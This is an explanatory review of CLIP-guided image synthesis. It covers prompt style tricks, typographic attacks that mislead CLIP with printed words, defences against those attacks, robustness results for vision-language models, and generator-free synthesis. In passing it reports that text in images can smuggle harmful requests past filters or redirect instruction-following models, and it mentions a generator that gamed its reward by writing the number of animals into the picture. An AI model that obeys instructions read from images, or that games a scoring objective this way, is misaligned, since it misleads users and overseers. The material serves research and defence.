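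Within BigGAN's range, the score could serve as a rough test of quality. For pictures of architecture, Colton and colleagues found that an average cosine of 0.29 or more almost guaranteed a detailed picture that fitted the prompt, and that about 80 percent of these pictures were also coherent enough for their purposes. Near-blank canvases scored even higher with another version of CLIP, so a score near 0.3 can indicate the quality of a generator's pictures but not of arbitrary pixels.

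Most prompts did worse than architectural ones. Colton and colleagues made 25 pictures for each of several prompts and counted how many they would be willing to show people. The share was around 20 percent for subjects in a particular artist's style. It averaged about 5 percent for imaginative scenes, with 25 percent for "A church in a desert" and none for "A palace with no windows". The palace prompt may have failed because the word "windows" adds windows to the picture regardless of the word before it. In a separate trial, a professional tattoo artist looked through 2,000 pictures and immediately rejected an average of 10 out of every 25, mainly because they did not fit the prompt.

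VQGAN+CLIP images rarely contain traces of a particular dog or bird, because the search does not choose a category. The full VQGAN system includes a second network, a transformer, that learned which codebook entries tend to appear together across a picture. VQGAN+CLIP omits this network, so the search can arrange the entries freely. The decoder still turns any arrangement into plausible fur, stone or foliage, but it does little to ensure that a sheep has one head or stands on the ground. ML Berkeley describes the results as more like sculpture than Big Sleep's painterly images, with a material quality even when the things they show could not exist.

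Shane's experiments with VQGAN+CLIP, in AI Weirdness' *The art of asking nicely*, fit this account. The prompt "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside" produced a hillside with sheep "embedded like weird molars". When Shane started from a picture of a green hillside without sheep, the search destroyed the original composition and added objects that could have been sheep or cauliflower. Liu and Chilton saw a related mismatch in a Cubist cat whose fur was entirely photorealistic. They also saw words from the prompt appear in some pictures, as Colton and colleagues did with Big Sleep.

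### "Unreal engine" and other style words

Users soon found that they could improve the images by adding certain phrases to the prompt. On 31 May, arankomatsuzaki (2021) posted on Twitter that adding "unreal engine" to a VQGAN+CLIP prompt dramatically improved the image, and that people were calling this the "unreal engine trick". Unreal Engine is software for making 3D video games. ML Berkeley credits the discovery to @jbustter on the chat server of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and suggests that CLIP's training data contained many game images with captions that named the engine. Another popular addition was "trending on artstation", which refers to a website where digital artists show their work.

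Shane tried such phrases on the sheep. Adding "Amazing awesome and epic" noticeably improved the picture. A longer prompt with Disney, ArtStation and Unreal Engine gave richer colours, darkened edges and a softly blurred background. The most effective addition for a realistic landscape was "dramatic atmospheric ultra high definition free desktop wallpaper". None of the phrases improved the sheep themselves, which became bundles of coloured cloth in the Disney version and looked like people crawling around under green blankets with "Award winning National Geographic Photography".

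VQGAN and the search could therefore do better than the flat first hillside, since the same program made a more striking one when the text changed. CLIP has no separate measure of quality. Its training included dull snapshots of sheep as well as good ones, and a caption that only mentions sheep fits both. Words like "wallpaper" describe the kind of page where attractive landscapes appear, so they make attractiveness part of what the text means, and therefore part of the score. They don't help with sheep, perhaps because it is hard to draw a body with the right parts in the right places.

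The same words also add content that the user didn't ask for. Liu and Chilton found that most prompts with "unreal engine" produced textured rocks and grass like those in a game, whatever the subject. Adding "by Bob Ross" to Shane's prompt improved the composition but gave the sheep the painter's hair. Colton and colleagues had a similar problem with the painter Tamara de Lempicka, because CLIP seemed to associate her rich colours with the portraits and cars she painted. If captions with her name nearly always accompany pictures with those colours and subjects, both help CLIP match the caption to its picture, and training doesn't require it to separate them.

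Some style words produced the wrong concept. "Mola" is a Latin American textile art, but it is also a kind of fish, and every picture that Liu and Chilton made in the mola style was mostly blue, with many subjects that looked like fish. They suspect this happened because VQGAN was trained on ImageNet, which contains many animals. That may have contributed, but the fish were stylized rather than photographic, and VQGAN never receives the word "mola". "Dark academia", a gothic fashion on social media, often produced a green-haired cartoon character, apparently from the series *My Hero Academia*. No ImageNet category accounts for that, so the confusion very likely comes from CLIP. When Simon Colton entered the prompt "Simon Colton", Big Sleep drew superheroes, because another person with that name has published pictures of superheroes online.

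Two annotators with art training also rated how well single pictures represented 51 styles, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ink wash painting scored highest, and other styles with distinctive colours or textures also scored well. Dadaism, which depends on satire and collage, averaged only 1.42. Internet styles averaged 2.41, compared with 3.11 for styles from before the 20th century, although Liu and Chilton had expected internet styles to score highest because CLIP learned from the internet. The ratings reflect VQGAN as well as CLIP. VQGAN is good at local texture, so a style made of brushstrokes would have an advantage over Dadaism even if CLIP's concepts of the two were equally good.

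There is better evidence that CLIP's concepts of well-known painters are visually accurate. Crowson and colleagues made six pictures from prompts of the form "a painting by" and an artist's name, then submitted each to Google's reverse image search. In every case, the most similar image was a real painting by that artist. They also found that they could combine two prompts by adding their losses, so that "a watercolor painting" plus "a baseball game" gave much the same picture as "a watercolor painting of a baseball game". For a style that covers the whole picture, it makes little difference whether a single prompt links the style to the subject or two prompts give them separately.

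### Judgements from people and other models

Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well pictures matched 12 prompts, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They told raters to score a good picture that missed the prompt lower than a poorer one that fitted it. The team compared VQGAN+CLIP with minDALL-E, an independent imitation of OpenAI's first DALL-E, and with the smaller GLIDE diffusion model that OpenAI had released. They chose the best of five pictures from each of the other two models but used the first picture from VQGAN+CLIP.

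| System | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| VQGAN+CLIP | 4.6 |
| GLIDE with CLIP guidance | 3.3 |
| minDALL-E | 2.7 |
| GLIDE with classifier-free guidance | 2.3 |

VQGAN+CLIP had the highest rating for 11 of the 12 prompts. The people who rated the pictures had no part in the optimization, so this is evidence that pictures with a high CLIP score can fit their prompts. But the test was small, probably with only six raters, since the average rating for each prompt is a multiple of one sixth, allowing for rounding. The developers of VQGAN+CLIP also wrote the prompts, and many named an art style, as in "an astronaut in the style of van Gogh" or "pickled eggs, tempera on wood". Such prompts suit a method that is strong on texture, and a distorted body is more acceptable in these styles than in a photograph.

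Running the search for longer also clearly did not make the pictures more appealing. Liu and Chilton ran VQGAN+CLIP for 1,000 rounds on 72 combinations of subject and style, saved the picture after every 100 rounds, and asked annotators to choose their favourite of the ten. The median choice was the picture after 400 rounds, and the most common was the one after 200. Later pictures tended to have harsher contrasts, while the earlier ones were softer. The annotators agreed only fairly well with each other.

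Liu and Chilton also found that changing only the random seed affected image quality. This suggests that the variation comes from the search, which can get stuck in different places depending on where it starts. Rewording a prompt without changing its keywords seemed to make no difference, but the two annotators in that test agreed barely more often than chance, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

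In *FuseDream*, Liu and colleagues made a picture for each of 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They then measured how often a model ranked the right caption for a picture first among 100, where the other 99 were random. They ran this test with both CLIP and an older retrieval model that had learned to match COCO pictures with captions, so the two models' results can be compared.

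| Pictures | Right caption first, according to CLIP | Right caption first, according to the older model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| Big Sleep | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream, best version | 98.5% | 66.1% |
| DM-GAN | 65.5% | 91.9% |

Big Sleep's pictures matched their captions better than the real photographs did when scored with CLIP, but far worse when scored with the older model. DM-GAN, a generator whose training had rewarded high scores from the older model, beat the real photographs on that model but not on CLIP. CLIP scores are therefore not a fair measure of pictures found by searching for high CLIP scores, even when a generator produces the pictures.

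FuseDream did nearly as well as photographs with the older model, even though it had optimized for CLIP. Averaging the score, which turned the dog into a cat, can only be part of the reason, since Big Sleep also averaged over many crops. FuseDream also used more varied augmentations and a better search. It tried 10,000 random latent codes, kept at most 15 of the best, and adjusted both the codes and the proportions in which it mixed them. Changing the proportions moves the picture a long way in one step, which helps when the search is stuck on a dog and can't reach a cat. The comparison changes the augmentations and the search together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

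Prompts with two objects remained difficult. For "a dog near a boat", FuseDream produced a boat with a dog-like sail, and for "a butterfly near a boat" it left out the boat. Both objects appeared when Liu and colleagues had the program generate two pictures, shrink one and place it on the other, and adjust both to raise the averaged score. The scores still came from CLIP, so the missing boat was at least partly due to BigGAN, which was trained on photographs that mostly show one object in the centre. The team also had to add a separate penalty to make the two pictures blend. Without it, an image of an elephant on a roof had a visible border around the elephant but got about the same CLIP score as the seamless version.

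## Written words that stand in for objects

Users of Big Sleep and VQGAN+CLIP sometimes found words from the prompt painted into their pictures. In March 2021, OpenAI reported that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP misclassify a photograph of it. Both effects arise because CLIP's image encoder gives a written word an embedding somewhat like that of the thing it names, so adding the word to an image raises the image's score for that thing.

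### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

In 2005, neuroscientists described neurons in the human brain that responded to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or the written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar neurons in CLIP. A neuron in an artificial network is a number the network computes on the way to its output, and it responds to an image if the image makes that number high. One neuron in a mid-sized version of CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders and the printed word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The paper contrasts these with a person detector from an older image classifier, which responds to photographed faces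 but hardly at all to drawn ones or to text.

The team also made images of written words, ran them through the image encoder and looked at which words ended up close together. The nearest neighbours of "Xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation", which are related in meaning but not in spelling. The test doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so the image encoder itself must arrange written words partly by meaning. A few neurons respond to spelling instead, such as one that detects the ending "-ing". The team found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

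### Mislabelled objects

A typographic attack makes a model misclassify an image by adding text to it. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and proposed such attacks as a research topic. In the best-known example, CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod with near certainty. Text that doesn't name the wrong category can also work. Dollar signs written over a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and OpenAI describes a finance neuron in CLIP that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

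To measure success rates, Goh and colleagues printed a text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in the same font and at the same positions. An attack succeeded if it changed CLIP's top category to the intended one. For an unaltered photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP gave "Chihuahua" a probability of 17.5 percent, the highest of any category. With "pizza" printed over the photograph, it gave "pizza" 83.7 percent and "Chihuahua" 1.5 percent. It classified a meerkat with "iPod" printed over it as an iPod, with a probability of 95.5 percent.

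The best attacks succeeded 97 percent of the time while changing about 7 percent of the pixels. Adding the word "trash" led a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features to label 95.4 percent of the photographs as waste containers. The rates were 62.2 percent for "shark" (great white shark), 46.5 percent for "meow" (Siamese cat) and 36.4 percent for "$$$" (piggy bank). Goh and colleagues searched for words that worked well, so these rates do not describe a typical word.

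Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, added misleading text to the images in ten standard datasets, and CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.55 to 34.59 percent. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, describe this behaviour as a tendency to "read first, look later".

### Words in generated pictures

If a written word raises a photograph's score, a search for high-scoring images should produce words too. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) gave an early account of this. The program starts with random curves on a white background and adjusts their shapes and colours until the drawing scores well. Its drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" has letters resembling "Yeti" in the top right corner. Words resembling "third" and "eye" are scattered through the drawing for "Third Eye", and the one for "Hashtag" repeats that word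 many times. For the prompt "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?", the program drew a smiling face followed by letters resembling "CLIPDRAW".

Frans and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how common it is. But they help explain where the letters come from. VQGAN and BigGAN were trained on photographs, some of which contain signs and labels, while CLIPDraw draws with curves that aren't trained on any images. The spelling must therefore come from CLIP, although curves probably make letters easier to draw.

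In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) measured how often text from the prompt appears in generated pictures. They used VQGAN+CLIP to make 1,000 pictures for real English words and 1,000 for random strings such as "vfnpcd", then ran text-recognition software on the results. They counted a detection if it covered more than a tenth of the picture and shared at least two letters with the prompt, which is a loose standard. Pictures for "peas", "time", "focus" and "police" showed the letters of the word as well as things associated with it. Random strings produced text more often than real words, probably because they have no other visual meaning. Showing the letters is not an error in that case, since hardly any picture would represent "vfnpcd" better.

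The team repeated the experiment with two altered versions of the CLIP score, one that emphasizes spelling and one that suppresses it. Detectable text appeared about 25 percentage points more often with the first version than with ordinary CLIP, and about 29 points less often with the second. Ordinary VQGAN+CLIP must therefore have produced detectable text in at least about 29 percent of its pictures. The generator and the search were the same in all three conditions, so the difference comes from CLIP's score.

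Searching for an image that strongly activates a single neuron can also produce words. When Goh and colleagues did this for a neuron associated with South Africa, the resulting image contained the text "Imbewu". None of them knew the word, and they then learned that it is the name of a South African television drama.

Random crops and other augmentations do little to stop a search from writing an object's name instead of drawing the object. Unlike the specks in near-blank images, a word remains legible after a shift, a change of colour or a moderate change of size. Words may also suit a search that averages over many crops, because they are compact and can be repeated across the canvas. The same fault has appeared outside CLIP-guided search. When researchers later rewarded a generator for showing the right number of animals, it learned to write the number in the image.

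### Suppressing the words

Makers of CLIP art dealt with unwanted text by adding a second prompt with a negative weight. The search then maximizes

cos(image, prompt) − w · cos(image, unwanted text)

where w sets the strength of the penalty. For the "Hashtag" drawing, Frans and colleagues used "Words and text" as the unwanted text with w = 0.3. Starting from the same random curves, the program now drew fewer words and added faces like those on social media.

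*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025), which makes pictures from CLIP without a trained generator, uses the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" for the same purpose. Fort and Whitaker say it stops CLIP from "spelling out" the content of the prompt. They set w to 0.3 for a varied set of pictures, and to 0.6 for pictures of a volcanic eruption in Iceland and of Cambridge on a winter night. Their method came four years after CLIPDraw, builds the image differently and uses three CLIP models together, but it still needed such a penalty. This indicates that the fault does not depend on one program or one set of weights.

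The penalty is not reliable, though. Frans and colleagues report that negative prompts often had a negligible effect, and they never found one that consistently improved quality. A penalty can fail if its weight, w, is too small. Suppose that painting the word raises the cosine with the prompt by 0.03 and the cosine with "Words and text" by 0.05. With w = 0.3 the penalty is 0.015, so painting the word still raises the total score. It lowers the score only when w exceeds 0.6, and a weight that large also discourages anything else that CLIP associates with text, including a shop sign that the user may want.

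### Is reading the label a mistake?

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in the Alignment Newsletter that it is too strong to say "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod" when it is shown the labelled apple. The photograph contains both an apple and the word "iPod", but CLIP has to complete a caption with a single ImageNet category. It may represent the whole scene correctly and still rank "iPod" above "Granny Smith", because no available caption mentions both.

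Web captions often repeat words that appear in the image, so recognizing written words helps CLIP match images to captions. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. They found text in 54.6 percent of the images. About 15 percent of all caption words also appeared in the image, or about 30 percent counting near matches, which allow for spelling errors by the text-recognition software. These shares may be higher than in unselected web data, because the makers of LAION-2B had discarded image-caption pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity score below 0.28.

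Lin and colleagues also erased text from images by filling in the area from its surroundings. The average CLIP score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing similarly shaped areas chosen without regard to the text lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. With CLIP's scale of 100, the difference of 0.029 between the two erased versions changes the odds that CLIP matches a caption to the image by a factor of about 17. A model that ignored writing would therefore be at a serious disadvantage when matching captions and images among thousands of alternatives.

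Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied to Shah that better prompts had already solved the problem, and pointed to demonstrations on Twitter and YouTube. If one of the captions mentions an apple with a piece of paper on it, CLIP can choose that caption. Shah accepted that the demonstrations showed CLIP does "know" what is in the picture. But they were individual examples and did not measure how often a better prompt helps.

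Azuma and Matsui later made such a measurement. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained a single extra token, a kind of artificial word, to put before the category name in every caption. In their own tests, the token raised accuracy by 9.61 points on synthetic typographic attacks and by 17.70 points on photographs of real labels, but lowered it by 0.64 points on ordinary images. The images and their embeddings were unchanged, so the embeddings must already have contained the information about the object. A later test, in which DALL-E 2 turned the labelled apple's embedding back into pictures, also suggests this. However, they found the token by training on attacked images, and a user would not find it by rewording a caption.

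Naming the right property in the caption is not always enough. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP on the Stroop task, in which people must name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green. On a white background, CLIP chose the colour named by the word for 81.1 percent of the images. In a second experiment, the background was also coloured and the captions mentioned the colour in which the word was written. CLIP chose the colour named by the word 59.5 percent of the time, the background colour 38 percent and the ink colour only about 2 percent. The more specific captions did not help, though this may be as much a failure to understand them as a preference for reading.

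Better captions also don't help image synthesis. Adding "an apple with a label" to the list of captions lets a classifier choose it instead of "an iPod", but it doesn't lower the labelled apple's score for "an iPod". When image synthesis searches for an image of an iPod, it uses only that score. Even a perfectly trained CLIP would have this problem, because the word "iPod" in an image does make a caption about iPods more probable.

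Shah and Branwen are therefore largely right about classification, where much of the error comes from the narrow choice of captions. When someone generates a picture by maximizing CLIP's score, the fault is partly in CLIP's concept, because its training did not require it to distinguish a picture of a thing from a picture of its name. Unlike the specks, this fault also clearly appears with ordinary photographs.

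### Labels against pixel changes

In March 2021, Fort's *Pixels still beat text* compared the strength of written labels with that of small, optimized pixel changes. Fort wrote category names by hand, photographed them and pasted the correct name on each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 percent.

Although the written label was a strong cue, nearly invisible changes to the pixels could still make CLIP assign a labelled picture to any category Fort chose. In one example, a sticker made CLIP classify a bird as a deer, and pixel changes then made it classify the same picture as a car with 98 percent probability. The probability was still 96 percent when Fort left the sticker untouched and changed only the rest of the image. Changes restricted to the sticker often failed, perhaps because it is so small.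 Adding another sticker after a successful pixel attack switched the answer back, and another round of pixel changes reversed it again, so the most recent change usually determined the answer.

The title therefore claims somewhat more than the experiments show. The pixel changes had the advantage of being optimized with CLIP's gradients, while the stickers were not optimized. Apart from the accuracy with correct labels, the evidence is also mostly individual examples. Still, the two kinds of attack clearly differ in how well they transfer. When Fort moved an altered sticker to a new image, the changes no longer made CLIP see a car. They had also damaged the word, so CLIP chose the original object. An unaltered sticker works on new images without adjustment, which makes words more dependable for a search whose result has to work across many crops.

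### Separating reading from seeing

Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether CLIP can read text that has no meaning. They made images of 20,000 real words and 20,000 random strings, then had CLIP match each image to the correct text among the 20,000 in its group. It succeeded for 76.4 percent of the real words and 61.8 percent of the random strings. Most of those strings were probably not in CLIP's training data, so it must be able to recognize letters and not only familiar words. CLIP also connects written words with their meaning. When the team gave its image encoder ImageNet photographs and images of category names, it matched 10.6 percent of the photographs to the right name, compared with 0.1 percent expected by chance.

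If reading and seeing are partly separate, it should be possible to remove one of them. The team trained a matrix W that reduces CLIP's 512 numbers to 256. The training rewards W for keeping a photograph close to its category name and close to a copy of itself with a random word printed on it. It also penalizes W for matching the printed word. A further term,

‖I − WWᵀ‖

where I is the identity matrix, keeps the directions that W selects at right angles and prevents W from stretching the space. This term turned out to be essential. Without it, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs collapsed to 12.9 percent, and every generated picture showed the same red pattern.

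On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, the version that suppresses spelling raised accuracy from 49.4 to 77.2 percent. This version also produced the pictures described above, which contained fewer words. Some still had a texture like writing, but it looked less like the Latin alphabet. Suppressing spelling also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 56.7 to 50.4 percent, so W removed some information about objects along with the spelling.

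In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found a more precise way to intervene. In the CLIP models they studied, attention heads copy information from an image's patches into a summary vector, which becomes the embedding. They trained simple classifiers to identify the object and the printed word from this vector at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

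They then looked for the heads responsible:

1. They printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to that area.
2. They ranked the heads by this measure and switched them off one at a time, so that they no longer wrote to the summary.
3. They kept a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text.
4. They stopped when ordinary accuracy would have dropped by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had not helped.

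Removing at most 10.1 percent of the attention heads raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading text by 17 to 22 points across five sizes of CLIP, and changed accuracy on the original photographs by less than one point. Increasing or decreasing the selected heads' attention to the patches made the misleading text more or less effective. This is good evidence that these heads carry the written word into the embedding and do not merely respond to it.

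Hufe and colleagues also compared their method with the learned token of Azuma and Matsui on one large CLIP model. The first three rows show accuracy on photographs of objects with real misleading labels, and the last three show accuracy on ordinary images.

| Test images | Original CLIP | Learned token | Heads switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (1,000 photographs) | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
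| Materzyńska and colleagues (180 photographs) | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT (110 photographs) | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Food | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Neither method is always better, and even the better one leaves many errors. The comparison on ordinary ImageNet images slightly favours the token, which was trained on the same 100 categories. Switching off the heads also makes the model lose some of its ability to read, which the last three rows do not show. Hufe and colleagues recommend switching them off where being misled by text is a greater danger than failing to read it, as in the diagnosis of skin cancer. Words printed on pictures of skin lesions lowered the accuracy of a medical CLIP model by up to 22 points, and switching off heads recovered up to 19.

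Another approach is to change the training data. *Less is More* (2023) trained CLIP on images after filtering out or blurring regions with text, and built a demanding test in which every ImageNet photograph has the name of the category that CLIP most easily confuses with the right one written on it. Lin and colleagues advise against training on captions that repeat the text in the image. CLIP models they trained this way became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to match pictures with captions in other tests.

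### Newer CLIP models and vision-language models

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest collection of real typographic attacks so far. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with a note that said "taxi". The 1,162 photographs include 660 different objects and 206 words. Each photograph also has a copy with the writing covered up and another with the word added digitally. The model has to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

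Across 99 models of the CLIP type, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points. Digitally added text lowered it by 36, so tests that use it somewhat overstate the effect of real notes. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's original large models fell from 99 to 40 percent. Guessing between the two options would give 50 percent, so this model chose the written word over the object in most cases. Larger models were no more resistant, and models that divide the image into smaller patches tended to do worse, perhaps because they can recognize smaller letters.

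Models of the same design got 88.7 percent right after training on an unfiltered collection, but only 71.2 percent after training on pairs selected for high scores from OpenAI's CLIP. This fits what Lin and colleagues found in LAION-2B. Images that contain words from their captions score well, so selecting by CLIP score favours them, and a model trained on the selected images learns to rely on the words too. Selecting for a high score therefore leads to more written words even when no optimizer alters the images.

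Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, take their visual input from a CLIP encoder. The four LLaVA models in the table all use the CLIP encoder in the first row, so comparing them shows how much the language model matters.

| Model | Accuracy with the writing covered | Accuracy with a misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, large, high resolution | 99.2% | 33.9% |
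| LLaVA-Llama3, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

With the same encoder, accuracy on the misleading notes ranges from 39.5 to 84.9 percent. The encoder must therefore pass on enough information to identify most of the objects, and the larger language model uses it better. LLaVA also has an advantage over plain CLIP because it receives information from the individual patches as well as the summary. Size alone does not prevent errors, since a 90-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 71 percent. The two best models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results probably understate how well the strongest current models would do on this simple test.

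It is less clear whether repairing the encoder helps such models. Hufe and colleagues warn that written words can bypass their defence by reaching the language model through the patches. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA a more resistant encoder, but saw no clear gain in robustness and a drop in general performance. By contrast, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that intervening in selected parts of the encoder, without further training, substantially improves how several large vision-language models answer questions about images with distracting text.

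CLIP itself is still used where a misreading has physical consequences. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests how printed stickers affect household robots that use CLIP to find the object they should pick up. *QuISE* (2026) describes how text in an image can also give instruction-following models a new task or carry a harmful request past filters that check only typed text. In those cases the model reads the words correctly but wrongly treats them as instructions from the user.

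## Getting recognizable pictures from CLIP without a generator

A generator trained on photographs stores a lot of information about fur, faces and buildings, so a picture made with one can't show how much of this CLIP has learned. Optimizing the pixels directly avoids using a generator but produces noise. In 2021, CLIPDraw produced simple drawings without a trained generator, and later methods have produced full-colour pictures. Some of these methods change how the search builds an image without changing CLIP, while others retrain CLIP's image encoder so that noise scores lower.

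### Coarse and fine grids

Direct Ascent Synthesis, the method of Fort and Whitaker, adjusts a stack of grids of different sizes instead of a single grid of pixels. The smallest has one cell, which tints the whole picture, and the largest has 224 by 224. The program enlarges every grid to full size, adds them up and computes

image = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σᵣ enlarge(gridᵣ) )

where r is the width of a grid in cells. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so every colour value ends up between 0 and 1. If all the grids contain zeros, the image is plain grey.

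At each step, the program shifts the image at random and adds noise, and then three CLIP models score it together. The program uses the gradient of that score to adjust all the grids at once, while the CLIP models' weights stay fixed. About 100 steps are enough to produce a picture.

Fort and Whitaker also compared versions of the method with and without its parts. Plain pixel optimization produced noise, but they got a coherent picture once they added the grids, the random changes and the additional models. The ordinary CLIP models must therefore contain enough information to guide a search toward a recognizable picture.

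The grids make broad patterns develop faster than fine noise. A cell in a coarse grid covers many pixels, and its gradient is the sum of those pixels' gradients. If those gradients would all darken the area, the sum is large and the cell changes quickly. If they point in different directions, as they do for fine noise, they mostly cancel. The search could still reach the same speckle as before, because the largest grid can produce practically any image by itself.

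A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the stack contains a grid of every width from 1 to 224 and that each step changes every cell in proportion to its gradient. A cell in a grid of width r covers (224/r)² pixels, so a smooth pattern grows about (224/r)² times as fast through that grid as through the finest one. A pattern with f waves across the picture needs a grid at least 2f cells wide. Adding up all the grids that can show it gives

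speed(f) ≈ Σ (224/r)², for r from 2f to 224 ≈ 224² · (1/(2f) − 1/224)

When their gradients are equally strong, a pattern with 2 waves across the picture grows more than 50 times as fast as one with 56 waves. After 100 steps, the image therefore consists mainly of large shapes, with some detail.

In photographs, the power of a pattern falls roughly as 1/f², so patterns with twice as many waves carry about a quarter of the power. Fort and Whitaker's synthesized images have a similar spectrum, which they present as a sign that the images are natural. But for coarse patterns the speed above is roughly proportional to 1/f, and power is the square of amplitude, so even a gradient of pure random noise, equally strong at every f, would produce changes with a spectrum close to 1/f². The match is evidence that the method avoids excess fine detail, but it is only weak evidence about what CLIP has learned.

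By contrast, the random shifts, the added noise and the use of three models change what the search maximizes. They penalize patterns that mostly work in one exact position and for one model, such as the specks in near-blank images.

### Retraining CLIP's image encoder

It is also possible to leave the search simple and change the model. In adversarial training, a program looks for the small change to an image that does the most damage, then adjusts the model's weights so that this change does less. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, applied this to CLIP. They kept the text encoder fixed and trained the image encoder on captioned web images to minimize the average of

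max over δ of [ 1 − cos(image + δ, caption) ]

where δ is a change to the pixels with a total length of at most 1.5. This is tiny, about one of 255 brightness levels per colour value on average. Training against it still changed CLIP's gradients considerably. The gradient for a text had looked like meaningless blocks, and afterwards it contained structures related to the text.

Ganz and Elad replaced ordinary CLIP in the CLIPDraw program with the retrained model, which they call CLIPAG. They made drawings for 100 prompts, with and without random augmentations, then used two other CLIP models to match each drawing to one of the 100 prompts, a test where guessing would be right 1 percent of the time.

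| Model guiding the drawing | Augmentations | Right prompt, ConvNeXt judge | Right prompt, ViT-H judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Without augmentations, other CLIP models recognized ordinary CLIP's drawings no better than chance. Adding augmentations and retraining the model each helped a great deal on their own, but augmentations helped more. Once the search used augmentations, retraining added almost nothing, as measured by ViT-H, the larger judge. But both judges are CLIP models that probably also respond to written words, so a drawing that spells out part of its prompt could count as a success.

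CLIPAG can also optimize pixels directly. Ganz and Elad drew blurry candidate images from a statistical model of small pictures, chose the one that best fitted the prompt, and then refined it using augmentations and gradient steps. They made 30,000 pictures for COCO captions and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of a set of generated pictures with those of real photographs; lower is better. CLIPAG's pictures scored 42.3, compared with 27.5 for OpenAI's first DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE. Ganz and Elad suggest that CLIPAG did worse partly because its pictures tend to be colourful and artistic, unlike most COCO photographs.

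Croce and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that needs no captions. It trains the new encoder φ to minimize

max over δ of ‖ φ_original(image) − φ(image + δ) ‖²

where δ can change each colour value by at most 4 of 255 levels. The altered image must therefore keep the embedding that the original encoder gave to the unaltered one. This makes the encoder less sensitive to small changes while keeping it compatible with CLIP's text encoder.

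Plain gradient ascent mainly gives noise with ordinary CLIP, but when they ran it with the retrained encoder, they could clearly recognize features of the target text in the images, including famous paintings and public figures. These images are better evidence about CLIP's own concepts than CLIPAG's pictures, because the retraining used only ImageNet photographs and no text. It could not have taught the model which painting goes with which title, so that link must come from CLIP's original training.

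In another experiment, Croce and colleagues used ordinary CLIP and averaged its embeddings over 32 randomly altered views of the image at each step. This also produced interpretable pictures, though the retrained models gave better ones with much less fine noise. Ordinary CLIP therefore contains many of the same concepts, and retraining makes them easier to turn into pictures.

Retraining also seems to bring CLIP's measure of similarity closer to people's. In the NIGHTS dataset, people chose which of two images looked more like a third. One ordinary CLIP model matched their choices 87.2 percent of the time, and its retrained version matched 90.6 percent, even though the retraining used no human comparisons. However, the retrained models classify ordinary images less accurately.

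### Training CLIP on its own bad pictures

Adversarial training starts from real images, so it does not directly train a model to give low scores to images that were never pictures of anything. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) adds this training. The method starts from random pixels and changes them to raise their score for a caption, then trains the image encoder to score the real photograph higher than the result. As the model improves, this process produces new false matches, and training lowers their scores too.

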